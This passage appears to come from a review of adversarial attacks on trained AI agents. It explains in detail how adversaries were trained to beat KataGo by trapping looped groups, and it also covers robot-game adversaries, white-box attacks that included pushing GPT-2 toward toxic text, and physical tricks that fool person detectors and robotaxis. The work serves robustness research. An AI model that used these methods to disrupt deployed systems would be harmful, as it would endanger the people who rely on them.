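An obvious response is to let the victim practise against the adversary. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes retraining victims for 20 million time steps, with half the games against the adversary and half against an ordinary opponent. The adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 10 per cent. But the retrained runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 57 per cent of their games, roughly 10 points more than before. A runner retrained against the adversary alone largely forgot how to deal with an ordinary blocker.

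Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack, training a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won 88 per cent of its games against that runner and 76 per cent against the original. The new adversary also lies on the ground, but it wins by tripping the runner up. They take this as a sign of progress, since the adversary could no longer win by confusing the runner and had to get in its way. However, once an adversary had trained against it, the retrained runner was still as easy to beat as the original had been.

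The researchers list several limits to their evidence. They tested only one family of simulated games and only victims trained by self-play. The adversary also had an unusually direct influence on what the victim observed, because moving a joint changed a number in the victim's input. A driver trying to confuse a self-driving car would have to do so indirectly, through a camera image.

### Adapting the attack to Go

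Go programs are harder to attack this way. A small error in a robot's joint movements can make it fall, but a Go program chooses among discrete moves, and a small change in its evaluation often doesn't change its choice. KataGo also looks ahead, so a trap works only if its search misses it. Wang and colleagues combined Gleave's attack with the kind of training that produced KataGo.

In a training procedure called victim-play, the adversary plays complete games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. A self-play program learns from both sides' turns, but if the adversary did the same, it would also learn to imitate KataGo.

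The tree search also had to change. An ordinary search considers a position in which it is the program's turn and follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × p(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate of the outcome after move c, p(c) is the probability that the program's network gives the move, N is the number of positions examined from this point on, N(c) is the number examined after move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with good estimated outcomes, and the second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has not yet explored much. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network and looks for the move that is worst for the program.

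This assumption would make the search reject most traps. Suppose a move wins if the victim makes a particular mistake in reply and loses if the victim replies correctly, and the victim makes that mistake 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary search assumes the correct reply, so it rates the move as losing. An adversary that accounted for how often the victim makes the mistake would give the move a 90 per cent chance of winning.

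Wang and colleagues therefore developed Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. On the adversary's turns, it uses essentially the formula above. On the victim's turns, the sampling version (A-MCTS-S) feeds the imagined position to KataGo's network and draws a move at random from the probabilities it returns. The attack needs gray-box access because the adversary has to query the network on positions that have not occurred in the game.

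Sampling predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it uses search. The recursive version (A-MCTS-R) solves this by running KataGo's entire search at every KataGo turn the adversary simulates. One adversary that had trained only against KataGo without search won 15 per cent of its games against KataGo at 8 visits when it used sampling, and 88 per cent when it used the recursive version.

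The recursive version multiplies the computation in the adversary's search by the number of visits the victim uses. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move would need up to about 2.5 million evaluations per move to simulate a victim with 4,096 visits. As a compromise, the adversary can simulate a weaker search than the victim uses. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which a sampling adversary had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo at a million visits. Simulating 100 visits of KataGo's search corrected three of the five mistakes.

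The researchers started the adversary's network from random weights, partly because their threat model ruled out copying KataGo's. A copy might also have just become a slightly stronger Go player, whereas a random network has not learned to avoid strange strategies. The starting point seems to affect which weakness the adversary finds. One adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to exploit a patch the researchers had added to KataGo's passing rules, and it lost to the unpatched program.

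An adversary trained from a random start loses nearly every game against KataGo at first, and a long series of losses contains little information about what to do differently. KataGo's design partly solves this problem. A network with this design also learns to predict, for example, which player will own each point of the board at the end, so it can learn about Go even from games it loses.

The rest of the solution was a 28-stage curriculum, a planned sequence of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary began against a very early one that used no search. When it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After reaching the strongest network, it faced that network with more and more search, from 2 visits up to 131,072, and had to win 75 per cent of its games to advance. The adversary had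 to complete the curriculum because different versions of KataGo have different weaknesses, and a strategy that worked against early networks did not work well against later ones.

Training the strongest adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, a much larger share than the robot adversaries needed. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's 57 million. Most of the computation went into the last stages, when KataGo had to search deeply before each move.

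An attacker without gray-box access could try to learn the victim's habits by watching it play. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, did this in the robot games by training a network to imitate the victim while they trained the adversary. Their best version won 89 per cent of games in Kick and Defend, compared with 80 per cent for the best earlier method they tested, but did no better than that method in You Shall Not Pass. Wang and colleagues note that the imitation took tens of millions of time steps and expect Go to require more.

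### What reading the victim's network adds

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave adversaries white-box access and measured how much it helped. They used Google Research Football, a simulated game in which each policy controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, then trained several kinds of adversary against every victim for another 50 million.

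The control adversary saw only the pitch. A second kind also saw the victim's probabilities for its next action and its estimate of how well the game was going. The probabilities showed what the victim was likely to do next, and the estimate helped the adversary judge its own position, because the two sides had opposed interests. A third kind saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, and a fourth saw all of this information.

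All three kinds of adversary with inside information did better than the control. The two that could see the activations scored as well after 5 million time steps as the control did after 50 million. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access favours defenders, because developers can always read their own system's weights and most attackers cannot.

The football results do not show how much of the adversaries' success came from exploiting weaknesses. Casper and colleagues call any policy adversarial if it is good at making the target fail, whether or not it is specific to one victim. Their adversaries also trained for as long as the victims had, so some may simply have become better at football. An adversary that can see its opponent's next move has an advantage even over an opponent without particular flaws.

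White-box access helped less in other tests. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, white-box adversaries learned faster to make the model produce toxic text, but the control had caught up by the end of training. Those adversaries altered the model's internal activations directly, which another participant in a conversation could not do. Casper and colleagues also found no clear gain from using white-box adversaries to make a simulated running robot more robust.

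### Neutral bystanders and rewards written by a language model

An adversary can be a bystander instead of the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that belong to neither side of a contest and affect the victims only through the space they share. They tested the attack in StarCraft II battles and a simple driving simulator.

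A bystander has no score of its own to maximise and may not have access to the victims' objective. Peng and colleagues rewarded it for two visible signs of failure: damage to the victims and delay in completing their task. Because the bystander observes only its surroundings, they trained a second network to estimate this reward from its sequence of observations.

In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines, the victims' win rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent when the neutral units attacked in this way. On a simulated highway with three victim cars and three adversarial ones, the victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent, and at an intersection it fell from 72 to 28 per cent. It is unclear how much of these large drops came from confusion and how much from obstruction. The reward for delay encourages a bystander to get in the way, and a car that blocks a lane will delay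 even a perfect driver. A test like the masking experiment would help to tell the two apart.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the adversary learns. A reward for winning gives an adversary little guidance while it is still losing, so they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write more detailed reward functions, but not to play. Four rounds were enough, and in each round GPT-4o proposed four functions, the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each one, and GPT-4o used the results to choose the best and improve on it.

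The second part of the method identifies the moments when a mistake would hurt the victim most. It replaces the victim's action with a random one at selected points and measures how much worse the victim does. The adversary then receives extra reward for disturbing the victim at those moments.

Across three of the robot games and three simulated highway tasks, the full method won between 54 and 91 per cent of the time. An adversary rewarded only for winning, as in Gleave and colleagues' attack, won between 27 and 68 per cent of the time. Most of the gain came from the new rewards. In Sumo Humans, for example, they raised the success rate from 37 to 60 per cent, and focusing on critical moments raised it to 65 per cent.

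The gain looks smaller beside the original results. Jiang and colleagues' version of the simple attack won 51 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and 68 per cent in Kick and Defend, whereas Gleave and colleagues reported 86 and 93 per cent, about the same as the new method's 85 and 91 per cent. The experiments are not directly comparable, partly because Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five training runs, but the difference suggests that how well researchers carry out an attack can matter as much as which attack they choose.

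The detailed rewards also make it harder to tell an exploit from good play. In Sumo Humans, GPT-4o's reward function rewarded the adversary for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, all of which would help against any wrestler, so a higher win rate could mean that the adversary had become better at sumo. Testing the adversary against other wrestlers that the victim can beat would show whether it had improved in this way.

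## How superhuman Go programs were beaten

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that beat KataGo in two ways. The first was to make KataGo end the game too early, and the second was to capture a very large group of stones that it had rated as safe.

### Capture, life and scoring

Go players place stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones from the board.

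An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive. The opponent can never capture it, because a stone placed in one eye has no liberties and leaves the other eye open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is usually dead, meaning that the opponent can capture it whenever they choose. If two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, each side tries to fill the other's liberties first, and the group with more liberties usually wins the race.

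A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules used in the experiments, each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but these rules remove stones only from areas that the opponent has made completely secure. Anywhere else, a dead stone counts as alive, and the empty points around it may count for neither player.

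### The pass attack

The first adversary encloses a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could capture the scattered stones if it kept playing. Instead it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the scattered stones still in place. Because of them, most of KataGo's territory doesn't count, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

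This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 chip, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go terribly, and a novice on the research team beat it by 253.5 points in one game and 314.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own network, which is much smaller than KataGo's, predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a neural network. The researchers conjecture that KataGo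 misjudged them because they were so unlike the positions that arose in its self-play.

Cruder opponents could exploit the same weakness. An opponent that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones entirely at random.

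A small amount of search protects KataGo from the pass attack, which stopped working once the program used 32 visits. This is probably because a search that tries passing soon reaches the end of the game, where the program can score the board by the rules instead of relying on the network's estimate. Some Go players also dispute whether a loss under these scoring rules is a real defeat.

The researchers wrote a rule by hand that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves are inside its own completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. However, the rule is harmful in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones, because it forces the program to play when passing is correct.

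### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that loops round and connects to itself, which they call a cyclic group, and then captures the whole group.

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small, square clump of white stones in one quarter of the board, which was dead by ordinary standards. Elsewhere, the adversary kept close to the edges and conceded the centre.

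KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the clump. At move 74, the adversary began to surround the ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo often played elsewhere during this time, as a strong player might when an area already looks secure. The black ring now lay between white stones inside and outside it, with no route to safety unless KataGo made one.

Until move 189, one well-placed stone would have saved the ring and kept KataGo far ahead. The expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the move. KataGo did not play it, and the adversary's next stone made the capture unavoidable. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

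The table shows how the finished adversary performed. It examined 600 positions per move in every match.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

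The adversary did at least as well against the original program as against the patched one, so it was not exploiting a quirk of the patch. The last two figures are less precise. With 50 games, a measured win rate of 72 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 58 and 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

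Training this adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and roughly 100 times as much as training the pass adversary. Much of that computation went into the last few percentage points of its win rate. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a huge margin because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the researchers' website, shows ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

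Even when KataGo wins, it may not have recognised the danger. The team's expert studied ten games that the adversary lost and found a loop, or a loop with one stone missing, in every game. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop but let it escape, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo escaped, but usually with moves that a player with a large lead might have made anyway.

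### Why looking ahead is not enough

KataGo's search uses the same network that misjudges loops to evaluate the positions it reaches. Looking further ahead therefore helps mainly when the search gets close enough to the capture that the network no longer misjudges the position.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo in ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

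Further training made the adversary's traps harder to detect. The researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself in 25 games from each of two groups. The average was 6.4 moves in games against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 8.4 in games where the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits. Two extra moves make a trap much harder to foresee because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a correct move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

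Early in training, the adversary learned to capture large groups that were short of liberties, many of which were not loops. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Capturing loops became its main tactic about halfway through training. It began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near the end, when it learned to set traps that took longer to close.

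### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary also won some games against two programs it had never trained against: 8 of 132 (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs learned through self-play and ran at settings that Wang and colleagues believe are superhuman. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted that the opponent would reply as KataGo does.

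These win rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games against a superhuman program, as Tony Wang points out in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack. Someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked player would be rated among the best 250 in the world, yet Wang, a weak amateur, beat the adversary. Wang adds that the adversary's wins against the two programs came from the cyclic attack.

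The low rates may also reflect the adversary's difficulty in steering an unfamiliar program into a loop more than that program's ability to judge one. David Wu, who created KataGo, tested this more directly by showing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo positions that already contained loops. In the same discussion, Wu reports that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable.

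The strongest evidence that the weakness is general is that a human player can exploit it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. In Pelrine's version, the player builds a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the program's stones in turn, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. In one game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and the outer ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

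Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time. According to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the loop in the remaining game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine went on to beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game starts. Wang and colleagues note that a professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.

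A match in July 2026 shows how unusual this is. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin received two handicap stones and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, but most observers still expected him to lose. The deciding game was a quiet contest for territory. By contrast, a strong amateur who knew about loops could give the program nine stones and still win, though the two matches used different settings.

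People disagree about whether Pelrine's wins count as a human beating the program. The explainer argues that they do, because players have always learned winning ideas from books, friends and computers. One commenter objects that a program with a large computing budget found the strategy. The weakness was indeed hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But it had to be found only once, and other players then reproduced the attack against several programs without repeating the training.

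### Why KataGo misjudges loops

For most of a game that it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the last chance to save the group. KataGo therefore loses because its network evaluates the position wrongly, not because it chooses moves that it rates as risky.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates each point of the board mainly from the points next to it. Information about a distant part of a group therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. To explain the losses, Wu suggests that the network learned to judge a group's safety by passing along a running total of liberties.

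Suppose each stone i in a line adds its own liberties, ℓ(i), to the total it receives from the previous stone:

m(i) = ℓ(i) + m(i − 1).

If no two stones share a liberty, the total at the end of the line is L, the group's correct number of liberties. A closed loop has no first or last stone, so the total keeps travelling round and grows by L on every lap. A loop with 6 liberties would appear to have 18 after three laps, enough to look safe in almost any race. To avoid this error, the network would need to track which stones it had already counted.

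Learning the more complicated rule would barely improve the network's results in normal play, because the simpler rule fails only on large loops whose safety is in doubt, and Wu estimates that these occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games.

Wu also altered positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a complete loop but the inner group remained trapped, and the misjudgement consistently disappeared. This is good evidence that the loop causes the error, but it does not show that the network is counting liberties repeatedly. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the general explanation was right, even if some details were wrong.

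A simple error in counting liberties seems a less likely explanation, since ordinary code supplies liberty counts as part of the input to KataGo's network. This feature was added because Go programs sometimes overlooked that a large group was about to die. The network may still miscount something more complicated, such as how many moves an opponent would really need to capture a group.

In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another local rule that fails on loops. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false and will not keep the group alive. In a loop, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. The rule alone would make a network underrate a looped group, whereas KataGo overrated the looped groups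 it lost, so the rule cannot fully explain the attack. But it shows that judging a loop piece by piece can go wrong in more than one way. Wu says nobody is entirely sure why the networks make these mistakes.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed only in the place or colour of one or two stones, so that a loop was complete in one position and broken in the other. The change made almost no difference to the score, the best moves or which groups were alive. They compared the network's activations on the two positions.

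The network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, breaking the loop clearly changed the numbers across the whole board in two or three channels. The same channels showed no unusual change in a control pair where neither position contained a complete loop. They also differed between the original network and a later one trained on looped positions, which suggests that learning about loops changed this part of the network.

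These channels are closely connected with the error but may not be where it starts. When the researchers compared networks from before and after training on loops, large differences began to appear around layer 21. They examined only a handful of positions, and finding different activations does not show that they cause the misjudgement. A more decisive test would be to change those channels directly and see whether the network then judged the loop correctly.

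Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same weakness in a program they built with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The network's design is therefore not the whole explanation. They suspect self-play instead, which fits the part of Wu's explanation about the rarity of loops better than the part about convolution.

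### Whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. If so, we could learn little about other trained systems from KataGo's defeats.

The researchers had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be robust. It is far better than any human, it looks ahead before it moves, and it learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. Tseng and colleagues add that an adversary in Go has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and that making a Go program more robust need not make it worse at Go. Someone trying to mislead a chatbot can write almost anything, and making the chatbot more cautious may also make it less useful.

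Other features of Go favour the attacker. One group can cover a large part of the board, so a program that misjudges it can lose the whole game. The cyclic adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, where it had room to build a loop. It could also practise against KataGo without risk, which would be much harder to do against a bank's fraud detector or a self-driving car on a public road.

Go also contains many problems in which a simple rule has to hold exactly over a long distance. In a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn, a chase runs diagonally across the board, and one distant stone can decide whether the fleeing group escapes. Go programs have often misread ladders, and KataGo relies on hand-written code to detect them. Wang and colleagues also built a position that Black can always win by connecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo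 played both sides from this position, it lost 40 per cent of the games as Black. A network that recognises patterns approximately may be especially prone to errors in such problems, which may be less common in other tasks.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow AlphaZero's method of self-play and search, so their shared weakness is closer to one observation about that method than to three independent failures. The simulated robots that lost to opponents lying on the ground are better evidence that the problem extends beyond Go, although they were far from superhuman and did not use search.

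Even if Go is a special case, KataGo is a counterexample to the claim that a system which outplays every human must also be hard to exploit. Whether Go is a special case matters more for estimating how often other highly capable systems have weaknesses this severe. That estimate would require similar attacks on strong programs in other games and settings, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

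## Unexpected tactics: behaviour the training did not cover

Whether a tactic is unexpected depends on what the victim trained on, not on how odd the tactic looks to a person. Large loops of stones were unexpected for the version of KataGo that lost to them, but not for a later version that had trained on looped positions.

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. If u(s) is how often situation s arises in use, and f(s) is the probability that the system fails there, its overall failure rate is

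Σ u(s) × f(s).

When distribution shift happens by chance, u changes for reasons unrelated to f, such as bad weather or a new road layout. An opponent instead looks for situations where f is high and changes u to produce them.

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes failures that involved no opponent. Waymo recalled its driverless taxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), a San Francisco passenger says the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

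Nobody had arranged those cones to fool a car, so engineers can count how often cars meet such closures and expect a similar figure next year. Past frequency is a much worse guide when an opponent chooses the situation, because a tactic that nobody has used can become common as soon as someone publishes it.

### Why a failing tactic probably exists

Training may cover only some of the possible situations and enforce good behaviour only in those. If so, and if an opponent can steer play into other situations, some unexpected tactic will probably make the system fail, and a determined opponent can probably find it.

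Training covers only some situations. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, had about 45,000 years of practice against itself, according to OpenAI (2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical game involves about 20,000 decisions, each with 8,000 to 80,000 available actions. No amount of practice could cover more than a small fraction of the possible games. OpenAI randomised parts of the training games, such as which characters took part, to prepare the program for a wider range of human strategies.

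**Training enforces good behaviour only in the situations it covers.** In other situations, performance depends on how well the network generalises, which it often does well. OpenAI Five trained with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside humans, which OpenAI had assumed would need special training. The simulated robots that lost to an opponent lying on the ground had little trouble with opponents that moved at random or went limp.

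These successes refute the claim that a system always fails in situations its training did not cover. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the system fails in some situation an opponent can create. Doing well in a few unfamiliar situations is weak evidence against this weaker claim, particularly if nobody chose them for their difficulty.

**An opponent can steer play into situations the training did not cover.** How far depends on what the opponent controls and how much of their position they must give up to get there. Someone approaching a security camera decides almost everything the camera will see of them, and the camera has no way to put them at a disadvantage for approaching oddly. A Go player makes only half the moves, and KataGo's adversary had to give up most of the board to set its trap. In games where small early losses grow, a player who tries this may lose before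 the tactic works.

Searching ahead might correct a network's errors even if the network generalises badly. Search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the cyclic attack. It also requires a reliable way to predict what happens next. The rules of Go provide much of this, but no comparable rules determine what happens on a street. OpenAI Five does not search and acts directly on its network's output.

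The effort needed to find a tactic is a better reason for doubt. Few people would use as much computation as the cyclic attack required just to win at Go. However, whoever finds a tactic first does most of the work, and other systems have lost to tactics that people found within a day.

### Marines against a person detector

Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, developed technology to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a test of this technology described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to touch the robot carrying the system without being detected.

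All eight people evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. The system had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of these tactics resembled that. All three were unexpected, but the box and the tree also concealed the person, so they come closer to deception.

Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled the story in an interview with Scharre. It lacks the figures that a proper evaluation would include, such as the detection rate for Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day. If the system would have missed many of them too, the somersaults explain less of its failure than they seem to.

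Six days of footage of one squad is also a very narrow training set. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test does not show what systems could do in 2023, let alone later. A modern detector may well recognise a somersaulting person. Scharre's broader point is that enemies keep adapting, so training data will always miss some cases. The test illustrates this well, but a single anecdote cannot show how often such cases arise.

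### Open play against OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019, and OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether people could consistently exploit it with "creative or out-of-distribution play". OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one bot. Irpan (2019) expected someone to find a "cheese strategy", a trick that the program would handle badly.

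OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams won the other 42 games. Its wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports identifies the winner as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses but had found no exploit as easy as those that beat hand-written bots.

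Brockman had an interest in saying so, but the results largely support him. The teams that won at least once won only 24 per cent of their games, whereas a team with a reliable exploit should have won most of its games. One team won ten times, which could reflect a repeatable tactic or just persistence, depending on how many games it played.

Members of the public played OpenAI Five for an average of two and a half hours each, which left them little time to find less obvious weaknesses. KataGo's adversary, by comparison, practised for about a million games. OpenAI Five also supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters, which ruled out many unusual tactics. The event is good evidence that OpenAI Five had no obvious weakness, but much weaker evidence about weaknesses that take longer to find.

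OpenAI Five was beatable, despite its record against the public. Berner and colleagues later trained a second version from scratch, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the first. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the first version's exploitability was at least about 0.96 out of 1. The second version had trained by self-play rather than against the first, so it probably won because it was better at Dota 2, not because it had found a particular flaw.

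In an earlier match, played in 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a strong human team. The audience then chose the program's characters for the third game, deliberately picking badly, and OpenAI reports that the humans won. A poor line-up would handicap any team, so this one loss does not show whether unfamiliarity with the line-up also hurt the program's play.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, won ten private games against two professionals in December 2018. A new version with a more restricted view of the map then lost a live game to one of them, MaNa. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the loss to MaNa exploiting "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly".

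The usual explanation for AlphaStar's loss is that MaNa kept landing a few powerful units in its base, but a commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports MaNa saying that this did not win him the game. It is hard to conclude much from one game with a changed interface and a disputed cause.

Later in 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on StarCraft II's ranked public ladder. DeepMind (2019) reports that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. Although AlphaStar had trained in a league that included opponents designed to expose its weaknesses, it still lost some games. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) admits having wrongly expected it to beat everyone.

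The ladder was a weaker test of exploitability than OpenAI's public event, because DeepMind tried to keep opponents from knowing they were playing AlphaStar. Scientific American reports that after 50 games some players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games, and DeepMind took further steps to hide the program. People who do not know they are facing a particular program cannot look for its weaknesses. AlphaStar's ranking therefore mainly measures its average performance against people playing as they normally would.

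### Traffic cones and robotaxis

In 2023, the group Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that flashed its lights and would not move until somebody removed the cone. The group was responsible for dozens of such incidents. It opposed plans to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services. California regulators approved the plans that summer.

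The attack required no technical knowledge. Fortune (2023) quotes the group's video instructions, which begin, "First, find a cone—they're everywhere." A reporter for Mission Local (2023) watched activists stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes. The effect was often brief because, in the group's experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

Neither company told KQED why the cones worked. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who has studied how ordinary objects affect self-driving software, thinks developers make the cars very cautious because a safety violation would be so serious. Wan did not use either company's software in that research. *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco* (Hope, 2023) says instead that the cones confuse the cars' sensors.

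If a cone works by blocking a sensor, coning is closer to tampering than to a tactic. If the car detects the cone and stops, the activists are using the shared environment to trigger a response that is usually sensible. Stopping may not be a mistake, because a human driver with a cone on the hood would also stop. The human would then get out and remove it, which an empty car cannot do.

Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at a time in 2023. By December 2026, its fleet had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and was adding about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Traffic cones can still trap the cars. Police in Denver believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September.

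Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man stops Waymos by pulling his car in front of them, then sets out cones, which the software treats as marking a no-go zone. A blocked road would stop a human driver too, so we can learn about the software only from its response to the cones.

The weakness may have lasted because removing it would be risky. A car that ignored cones more often would be harder to trap but more likely to enter a construction site, the fault that led to Waymo's recall in June. To avoid both errors, it would have to infer why a cone is there.

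### What the Generals.io agent's losses show

Despite unusually narrow training, one program has done very well against the public at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players build armies, spread across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own territory and the squares next to it. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained the program for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from games against its current self, with no human examples and no reward except for winning or losing.

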